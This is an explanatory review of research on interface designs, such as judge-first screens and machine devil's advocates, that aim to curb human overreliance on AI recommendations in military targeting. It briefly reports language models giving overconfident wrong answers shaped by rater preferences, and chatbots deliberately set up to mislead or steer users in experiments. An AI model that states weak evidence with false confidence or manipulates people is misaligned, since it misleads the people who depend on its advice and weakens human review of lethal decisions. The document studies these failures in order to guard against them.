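# Cognitive forcing and devil's-advocate designs against overreliance on AI recommendations in military targeting

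## What problem are these designs meant to solve?

Armed forces use decision-support systems to help choose what to strike. This software gathers data from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and written reports, then suggests options, but an analyst, planner or commander formally decides. People often accept the software's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. Cognitive forcing and devil's-advocate designs are changes to the interface that try to prevent this by making the person reason about a recommendation before approving it. Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, and most of the experiments come from civilian research on how people use computers.

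How long the person has to reason depends on the target. Staff plan strikes on deliberate targets in advance, usually with hours or more for review. A force must strike a time-sensitive target within a short window or lose the chance. Commanders also care about tempo, the speed at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent, and any extra review step reduces it.

### What the user sees

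A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the user works on one map that combines many feeds; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. When the user selects a box, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. The system also includes a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, which answers typed questions, analyses documents that users upload, looks for patterns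 across thousands of detections and helps develop possible courses of action. In early 2026 this model was Anthropic's Claude, which President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out after a contract dispute. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more like an interface to the other models.

That limit may restrict less than it seems to, since a written summary of the evidence about a building can determine whether someone approves a strike on it. In an invented case, an analyst asks an assistant of this kind about a warehouse on the edge of a town. The assistant replies in two sentences that the building is a military depot, with high confidence, based on satellite imagery and two reports. The imagery turns out to be a single fourteen-month-old picture of army trucks at the loading doors. Both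 reports mention ammunition deliveries, and both trace back to the same informant.

The evidence is much weaker than it looks in the reply. If two independent witnesses each made "depot" three times as likely relative to "ordinary warehouse", together they would multiply the odds by nine, but one witness's story repeated in two reports multiplies them by only about three. The picture shows who used the building fourteen months ago, and a food wholesaler may have moved in since, so the analyst can't tell from the reply whether the army is still there. Similarly outdated information preceded the 2026 US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

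### Ways to get it wrong

Overreliance means accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose an AI recommends striking a warehouse that an army has used as a depot. If a wholesaler has since taken over the warehouse and the analyst approves the strike, that is overreliance. If the army is still there and the analyst rejects the recommendation, that is underreliance, and the depot goes on supplying the enemy. A design that made people distrust every recommendation would reduce overreliance by causing underreliance, so a fair test has to count both errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, so someone who accepts eight of ten wrong answers has an overreliance of 80%.

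Automation bias is the broader tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence and to miss what the machine did not flag. Approving the strike on the warehouse because the assistant labelled it a depot would be an error of commission, while overlooking a clinic next door because no yellow box appeared around it would be an error of omission. Interfaces that make people slower to accept a recommendation mostly address errors of commission, because with an omission there is no recommendation to question.

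US policy still requires humans to select all targets, as Defense One notes. But human approval only works as a check if the approver would have refused a bad recommendation. The approver often works from the same screen that shows the software's suggestion, and so sees the same selection of evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues also worry that a machine's errors can go through while appearing to be human choices. The record afterwards shows that a person made the decision, whether or not that person examined anything.

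Sources differ on how far this happens in practice. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour. Its main evidence is an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. That comparison measures output, so it does not show how often those 20 people would have caught a wrong label. Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that the software let targeting move faster than people could validate it.

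### Two explanations of why people accept wrong advice

The more familiar explanation is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two modes. System 1 is quick, automatic and based on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, analytical and tiring. Most everyday decisions go through System 1 and turn out fine, and experts rely on it too, because long experience teaches them to recognise patterns. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the theory to AI advice. It argues that people rarely read an AI's reasons case by case and notice the bad ones, as designers had hoped. Instead they form a general impression of whether the AI is competent, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. On this account, the analyst glances at the reply about the warehouse, registers that it contains reasons, and moves on. If this is right, the remedy is some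 kind of interruption.

Vasconcelos and colleagues disagree that overreliance is a more or less inevitable product of human cognition. People do override machines when they have cause to; few would send an auto-suggested reply to an important email from their boss. On their account people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. A simplified version is that a person checks when

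p × B > C

where p is the chance that checking will catch an error, B is the value of catching it, and C is the effort that checking takes. An explanation will then reduce overreliance only if it lowers C by enough.

Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to identify the real exit among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions the AI also explained its choice by highlighting a path from the start to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in easy and medium mazes, but reduced it in the hardest ones, which were on a 50-by-50 grid. Solving a maze of that size alone is laborious, whereas following a line to see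 if it crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The second study replaced the highlights with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze step by step. These directions did no better than no explanation. In the third study, which was exploratory, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it broke through a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version. The fourth study varied the reward rather than the effort, and people overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants put a higher value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. Overall, explanations helped only when checking them was clearly easier than doing the task.

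It is unclear how well this carries over to targeting. A wrong answer in a maze is visible to anyone who follows the line on the screen, but the reply about the warehouse shows no such error. To check it, the analyst would have to open the picture, find its date and trace both reports back to their origin, which is close to doing the assessment again. That makes it more like the written directions, where the explanation had no effect. High stakes may not make up for this. B is enormous when lives depend on the answer, but the analyst's decision to check depends on the benefit as it appears at the time, and p can look very small when the system is generally reliable.

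The two accounts are partly compatible, since Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing functions as one way of changing the effort involved. The accounts differ in whether they suggest that a designer first try interrupting the person or making the flaw easier to find.

### Why fluent text makes it worse

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the risks of humanlike AI text that people can mistake smooth, confident prose for accuracy because it is easy to read. Some of the confidence comes from training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time.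 It combines that rate with how often each model was confidently wrong, and estimates the risk of a person relying on a confidently wrong answer at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for a much smaller model.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on confident wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and to give the tempting answer, with a short rationale, to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% right. With it they got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was not. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence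 from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender.

If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an approver with those two rates would stop about 20 of them, along with about 66 of the 900 good ones. Nearly 9% of the approved recommendations would still be wrong, compared with 10% with no approver at all. People solving puzzles in a university laboratory are a poor stand-in for trained analysts, and the real rates could be better or worse. Still, human approval can add little when the approver accepts right and wrong advice at similar rates.

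When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. They still accepted more than half, and an analyst may wait weeks to learn what a building was, or never find out. A 30-second time limit lowered overall accuracy, but there was no reliable sign that it made people less selective about which advice to follow. People with a higher need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong.

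For the warehouse, the right answer may well be "I don't know yet", and AI advice seems to make people less willing to give it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to the advice cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Small payments for accuracy, with penalties for errors, restored only a little of the lost caution. The last experiment is probably the closest to a targeting screen, because the advice appeared without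 anyone asking for it, and refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

Neither of these two sets of experiments varied the wording of the advice, so they show the effect of having an answer available more than the effect of fluent prose. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating style. In its experiment, paid participants took a quiz while a chat partner, either a paid human or a 2024 version of Claude, argued for a right or a wrong answer. People taking the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62% when a human did. Of the features of style compared, Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" had the clearest link to its advantage, though this is a correlation and the researchers treat it with caution. The advantage also shrank by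 about a point with each question, and people followed Claude less after they had confidently seen through one of its wrong arguments. Repeated exposure to visible errors may therefore teach some scepticism, but this is less useful if the errors rarely come to light.

Hesitation alone does not seem to be enough to prevent overreliance either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people responded. One pattern linked to high overreliance was doubting an answer, asking the same chatbot more questions, and then accepting it.

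### From the emergency department to the interface

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason before going on. The idea took shape in emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians can learn to catch them by monitoring their own reasoning. At this stage, forcing was a mental habit that doctors learned in training. For example, a doctor who knows that people tend to stop looking after finding one fracture might make it a rule to search for a second.

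Ten years later, Croskerry and two co-authors (2013) included forcing functions in a review of the major strategies against bias. Buçinca and colleagues make a distinction that matters for software. Education tries to improve future decisions, while a forcing function acts at the moment of decision, as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out or a demand to rule out an alternative. They read the clinical studies as favouring forcing functions.

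The training approach has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals with debiasing training made fewer diagnostic errors, and another study in which training in forcing strategies did not help medical students. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, also calls the research mixed, with a tendency towards some benefit. Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI interfaces in an experiment with 199 people.

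Three families of design are relevant to targeting. One, the judge-first design, hides the AI's recommendation until the person has recorded a judgment. For example, an analyst would have to write down what a warehouse is, based on the picture and the reports, before seeing that the AI had labeled it a depot. This makes it harder to accept the recommendation without thinking, but it doesn't make the recommendation easier to check.

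A machine devil's advocate is an AI component instructed to argue against a recommendation or a group's leading view. Here it might point out that army trucks also collect food. A similar design sets out several hypotheses (a depot, a wholesaler, an empty building) with the evidence for and against each. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) prefers this kind of tool, which helps people test their own hypotheses, to the usual "recommend and defend" pattern, in which the AI gives its conclusion and then its reasons.

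An evidence-gap display shows which evidence is missing, out of date, conflicting or assumed. For the warehouse, it would put the date on the picture, count the two reports as one source, and mark the current occupant as unknown. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort, there is the most direct reason to expect this family of designs to work, because it does the tracing that the analyst would otherwise skip. But it can trace the reports only if someone recorded where each one came from.

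## Does it help to make people judge before they see the AI's answer?

The main reason to have people judge first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An analyst who has read that a warehouse is a military depot starts asking whether it could be a depot instead of what it is, and a picture of army trucks at the loading doors is enough for them to answer yes.

### What the recorded judgment is for

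On a judge-first screen, the analyst starts with the picture and the two reports, without any label. Before continuing, they must enter what they think the building is and how sure they are. They can only get that from the evidence, which gives them some reason to check when the satellite took the picture. Suppose they write "can't tell, the picture is fourteen months old", and the assistant then identifies the building as a depot with high confidence. The analyst now has a specific question to answer, which is what could justify so much more confidence than their own. They open the assistant's sources and find the same old picture and two reports that trace back to one informant.

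Making people judge first can work only if the form accepts "not enough evidence" as an answer. The form also has to ask before the AI's advice arrives because, in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, AI advice made people less cautious and paying them for accuracy restored little of that caution.

The analyst can also compare their answer with the AI's. Suppose an analyst and an AI each sort 100 buildings into depots and non-depots, each gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will agree on 68 buildings and disagree on 32. The AI will be wrong on about 4 of the 68 (6%) and 16 of the 32 (half). Rechecking the 32 would therefore cover 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes. Without the analyst's separate answers, no one would know which 32 to recheck.

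In practice the mistakes will often be related, because the analyst and the AI work from much of the same evidence. If the analyst glances at the trucks, misses the date and writes "depot", the two answers match and nobody looks again. If that happened with 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes, comparing answers would expose only 5. The comparison could also do harm, because two matching judgments look like confirmation even when both come from one informant.

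There is fairly good evidence that people who answer before seeing the AI's answer are less anchored on it. Answering first is also supposed to make people treat a difference between the two answers as a reason to look again, but the evidence for that is poor.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1%.

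The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control when it was wrong. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. With each suggestion it listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible substitutes, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. An attentive person could catch the mistake by comparing the listed ingredients with the photograph.

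Some people worked with no AI. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these with three forcing functions:

- **On request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Judge, then update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
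- **Wait:** people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

Each participant tried two versions, each with 12 scored meals, three of which the AI got wrong. The analysis covers 199 people, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the study does not report.

| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanation | AI with forcing function |
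|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People found the right ingredient about half the time on their own, but almost never when the AI gave a wrong suggestion with an explanation. Forcing functions recovered a little under half of that loss, so people still did much worse than without the AI. Forcing functions cut agreement with the wrong AI from 64% to 48% on the choice of ingredient. On the full answer, which includes the substitute, agreement fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

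Across all the meals, forcing functions made no difference to accuracy, even though they clearly helped when the AI was wrong. The likely reason is that they did slight harm when it was right. Working back from the table, people with ordinary explanations must have picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time when the AI was right, compared with roughly 67% for people with forcing functions. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled the larger gain on its bad suggestions. Some of the reduction in overreliance therefore came with more underreliance. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Picking the wrong ingredient is about equally bad whether it comes from overreliance or underreliance, but bombing a food wholesaler and leaving a depot standing are not equally bad.

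People also found the forcing designs more complex. They resisted wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least, and most of the benefit went to people with a high need for cognition.

The study is often cited in support of judge-first designs, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions. Waiting 30 seconds did about as well as committing to an answer. This is weak evidence that the three are equally good, because on average fewer than 50 people tried each one and each person saw only three wrong suggestions in it. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether people benefited from recording a judgment or just from slowing down.

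Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, suggests using the effect of a plain interruption to estimate how much paying attention helps on its own, then comparing more elaborate designs against it. By that standard, a judge-first design would have to improve on the 30-second wait, and in this experiment it didn't detectably do so.

### Holding back part of the explanation

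Designers could also show the suggestion but leave out some of the reasoning, so the person has to fill in the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

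*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the effort-based account of Vasconcelos and colleagues. If a full explanation lets someone see the AI's mistake quickly, hiding part of it makes the mistake harder to find.

The comparison would probably give a different result if the explanation were hard to check or mainly made the AI look competent.

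### Changing only the order of the advice

The cleanest test of a judge-first design is to give everyone the same advice and change only when they see it. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports such a test, in which people did better when they judged first. In the study, 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the risk that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial, and another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person saw 40 real cases with known outcomes, and most also saw a statistical model's prediction.

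Green and Chen scored each prediction as

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect prediction scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.75. People working without the model averaged 0.750 for defendants, so they did no better than that. The model scored 0.803. People who saw the model's prediction alongside the case scored 0.774, and people who had to make a prediction first and could then revise it scored 0.782. For loans the order was the same: 0.757 alone, 0.802 with the prediction alongside, 0.813 with judge-first and 0.823 for the model.

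For defendants, showing people the model's prediction alongside the case closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the model, while having them judge first closed 60%. For loans, the figures were 68% and 82%. Judging first was the best of five ways of presenting the advice in both settings. The others included adding explanations and telling people the outcome after each case. But the differences in individual predictions were tiny, and it took a very large sample to detect them.

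Judging first also reduced a racial disparity in how people adjusted the model's predictions. When people saw the prediction alongside the case, their adjustments were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, compared with 0.6 points when they judged first.

Judging first did not make people better at telling when to trust the model. No version led people to reliably depend on the model more in the cases where it was more accurate. When people judged first, those who happened to see a more accurate set of predictions tended to rate the model as less accurate. Because the model was better than they were, people generally improved by agreeing with it more, which is a different skill from catching its mistakes.

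Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the same change on professionals. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, and had each of them check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings from the start. The other eight saw them only after entering their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

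The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Comparing findings rated just above and just below the 60% cut-off gives a sharper test, because they should look much the same apart from the triangle. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points when they saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points when they had answered first. This is good evidence that answering first weakens anchoring in experts. But nearly all of the effect came from findings that were not urgent. For critical findings, the two groups reported 67% and 65% of the flagged cases, respectively, perhaps because radiologists took more care with those anyway.

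The effect on accuracy was small. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the right answer is clearest there. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for those who saw the output from the start, and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, differences of this size could be chance. The researchers also note that an earlier experiment of theirs, which had a similar set-up but used lay participants, found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

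As in the meal experiment, people who answer first follow the AI less, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Answering first therefore helps overall only if the AI is wrong often enough, or if accepting its mistakes does enough harm.

A trial with doctors suggests that making people judge before they see the AI's answer can do more harm than good. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned clinicians to use an AI either before or after making their own assessment. Those who used the AI first scored 85%, those who used it second scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to action, clinicians who used the AI first did 8.9% better than those who used it second. The AI alone scored 87%, so there was a lot to gain from agreeing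 with it. These scores do not show how often each group accepted a wrong suggestion.

### When there is less time

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that whether it is better to work alone before or after using a chatbot depends on how much time people have. The researchers gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. People had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

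With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but barely helped people who had the chatbot from the start, who also remembered less of the documents. One plausible explanation for the 10-minute result is that people can't read everything and form a view in that time, so early help with the reading is worth more than an independent opinion.

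A planning team working on a deliberate target is more like the 30-minute group, and a crew with a time-sensitive target is more like the 10-minute group. If the result carries over to targeting, having people judge before they see the AI's answer would suit deliberate targets but could make decisions about time-sensitive ones worse.

I would not lean on this too heavily, though a military that tried such designs could reasonably start from it.

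Zhi and colleagues did not make anyone record a judgment, and they scored the essays on the quality of their arguments, so the results don't show whether people would have caught a wrong answer. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so asking users in a trial which design helps them think would probably not reveal much.

### What people do with their first answer

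Judge-first designs depend on people giving a real first answer and then using it sensibly. There are several ways this could fail.

People might enter a token judgment just to unlock the assistant's reply. An analyst could, for example, type "depot, medium confidence" for every building. The design would then take time without any benefit, and it would leave a record that appears to contain two independent judgments.

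Most participants in Green and Chen's experiments were clearly not typing in just anything to get past the screen, which is some evidence against this worry. Their first predictions, made before they saw the model's, were better than those of people who never saw the model (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans). They also seem to have learned to make better predictions by seeing the model's on earlier cases. But they did 40 cases in one sitting and earned more for accurate predictions. An analyst who fills in the same form every day for a year may behave differently, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

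Other results on making people write something are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that warns users when a chatbot seems to be manipulating them. The 150 participants talked to chatbots instructed to steer them towards particular choices. Without the tool, people went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. A plain warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from having no tool or from the plain warning. However, each group had only about 30 people, and responding to a warning is not the same as judging a case first. The paper also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

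It may help if the person's answer affects what the AI does next. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for choosing investments. One recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their plan and their reasons, then added comments to their text, so a token answer would get them very little. In a study with 21 people, the commenting assistant led to slightly better decisions, while the recommending one took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. For the warehouse, the analyst might write "depot, because of the trucks", and the assistant could add that the picture is fourteen months old. An assistant that builds on the person's reasoning might also reinforce a bad line of thought, and the study is too small to provide much evidence about that.

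People who give a good first answer seem to rarely drop it when the AI's answer differs. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied decisions in medical emergencies, where participants chose a response against a countdown clock and some chose before an AI recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was wrong, participants kept a correct earlier answer in 29 cases and switched to a wrong one in 2. Nobody had to answer early, so those who did may have been the more confident ones.

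The same figures suggest that the opposite failure, sticking to a wrong first answer, is much more common. When the recommendation was correct, participants kept a wrong earlier answer in 51 cases and switched to the right one in 15. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight radiologists who answered first also rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, and 5% of those that conflicted with its flags. They were also less likely than radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it, even though their disagreement should have been the most informative.

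The weakest point in the case for judge-first designs is that answering first seems to protect people from the AI's answer partly by anchoring them on their own. The radiologists also considered the case finished, and reopening it takes effort. Answering first protects an analyst who correctly writes "can't tell" from a confident wrong reply, but an analyst who writes "depot" may well keep that answer when the assistant raises doubts.

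One response is to have someone other than the first person settle disagreements with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides only if they disagree. In every dataset they examined, this was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Their explanation is that people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In the earlier example with 100 buildings, a second analyst who was also right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the others', would raise the total from 80 correct answers to about 90.

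The procedure needs a second analyst for about a third of those buildings, and shared evidence is still a problem. If the second analyst gets the same picture and the same two reports, they may well break the tie in favour of "depot". They would be more useful with a newer picture, or at least with time to ask for one.

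## Do counter-arguments and alternative hypotheses help people catch a wrong recommendation?

An analyst who disagrees with the AI knows that something may be wrong, but not what. Counter-arguments could give the analyst something specific to check. For example, an analyst who reads that army trucks also collect food can find out whether the warehouse sells food.

A language model can write a plausible objection to a correct recommendation as easily as to a wrong one. A good design therefore has to change people's minds more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. Few experiments measure this difference directly, and many report only overall accuracy or how people felt about the discussion.

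### Four designs for the same warehouse

Suppose the assistant has again called the warehouse a depot, with high confidence.

A machine devil's advocate produces arguments against that label, such as that the picture is fourteen months old and that the army also buys from ordinary wholesalers.

In a debate, one model argues that the building is a depot and another that it is a wholesaler. When the second model brings up the army's food purchases, the first can reply that both reports mention ammunition. The analyst reads the exchange and decides.

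With a hypothesis-driven display, the analyst picks a possibility, such as "wholesaler", and the software lists the evidence for and against it without giving a label of its own. The analyst can then do the same for "depot" and "empty building".

A plan critic starts from what the analyst has written. If the plan is to strike at night because the building will be empty, the critic might point out that wholesalers often load lorries before dawn. But a critic that looks only for flaws in the plan may never question whether the building is a depot, because the analyst has already assumed it is.

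### What human devil's advocates achieved

Organisations assigned people to argue against plans long before language models existed. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate attack a recommendation generally made better decisions than people who had only the expert's recommendation.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really held a minority view with people who played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in others. The devil's advocates sometimes led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

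Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, give two reasons why a person playing devil's advocate can be ineffective. People may argue badly for a view they don't hold, and they may worry about losing the group's acceptance. Software doesn't need the group's acceptance, which is a good reason to give it the role, but everyone knows that it objects because someone told it to.

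If an experienced imagery analyst sincerely objects that a picture doesn't show a depot, the objection is evidence even before colleagues hear the reason, because the analyst would probably have kept quiet about a convincing picture. A program that objects to every label provides no evidence merely by objecting, so it can help only by pointing to something people can check.

### A machine critic in group discussions

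Chiang and colleagues tested machine devil's advocates on 350 people, who worked online in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and then voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the AI's training data. In the experiment, the AI was right about 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

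Some groups discussed the cases by themselves. The others had one of four critics, all built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The critic challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three short questions at the beginning or joined the discussion, replying whenever someone argued for the position it opposed.

Of the four critic designs tested, only the one that argued against the AI and replied to people made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because when four designs have no effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 0.05 threshold can be nearly one in five. None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups accepted the AI's wrong predictions, which is the effect a targeting cell would most want.

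The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants that the AI had seen in training. The critic's effect was not reliable for unfamiliar kinds, where people most needed a warning. Chiang and colleagues suggest this is because the critic received the AI's prediction but nothing about the data behind it, so it had no basis for pointing out that a defendant was unlike those in the training data. A critic of the depot label would have the same problem if it received only the assistant's two-sentence reply, because it would need the picture's date to object that the picture is old.

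Groups seemed to accept slightly more of the AI's correct predictions when the critic only asked opening questions about the AI's prediction (p = 0.062). This may be because a weak objection reassures people, much as role-played dissent can strengthen the view it opposes. Such reassurance would be useful when the AI is right, but dangerous if it led people to accept a wrong recommendation.

Groups with the one successful critic wrote about 200 more words than groups with none. They were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest and rated the information from their teammates less highly. Evaluators who relied on satisfaction scores might therefore reject the most accurate version.

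### When some people in the room have more power

The most junior member of a targeting cell may be the one who notices a problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied this with 48 Korean participants in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Each group held two discussions, and in one of them a language model posted a counter-argument after about every eight messages.

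Everyone was more satisfied with the discussions that included the AI. Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, but they did not feel significantly safer expressing disagreement.

In a larger study of 96 people in 24 groups, the same team again found that the AI's counter-arguments made juniors more satisfied (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). Yet the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

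In another version, juniors could send the AI a private message, which it rewrote and posted as its own opinion. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but the juniors' sense of safety fell to 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in discussions without AI. Some had expected their views to carry more weight if they came from the AI, but saw the seniors overlook them. Only 12 juniors tried this version, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

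The tasks in these studies had no right answer, so the results do not show whether the AI's dissent improved decisions. They suggest that people can feel better about a discussion even when its outcome is much the same. If so, an objection recorded in a targeting cell's log could mislead later readers, much as a token first answer could.

Anonymity has another drawback in the warehouse case. Colleagues have good reason to listen to a junior officer who has seen the files and knows that the two reports come from one informant. When the same point appears under the AI's name, it looks like another automatic objection.

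### Hearing both sides

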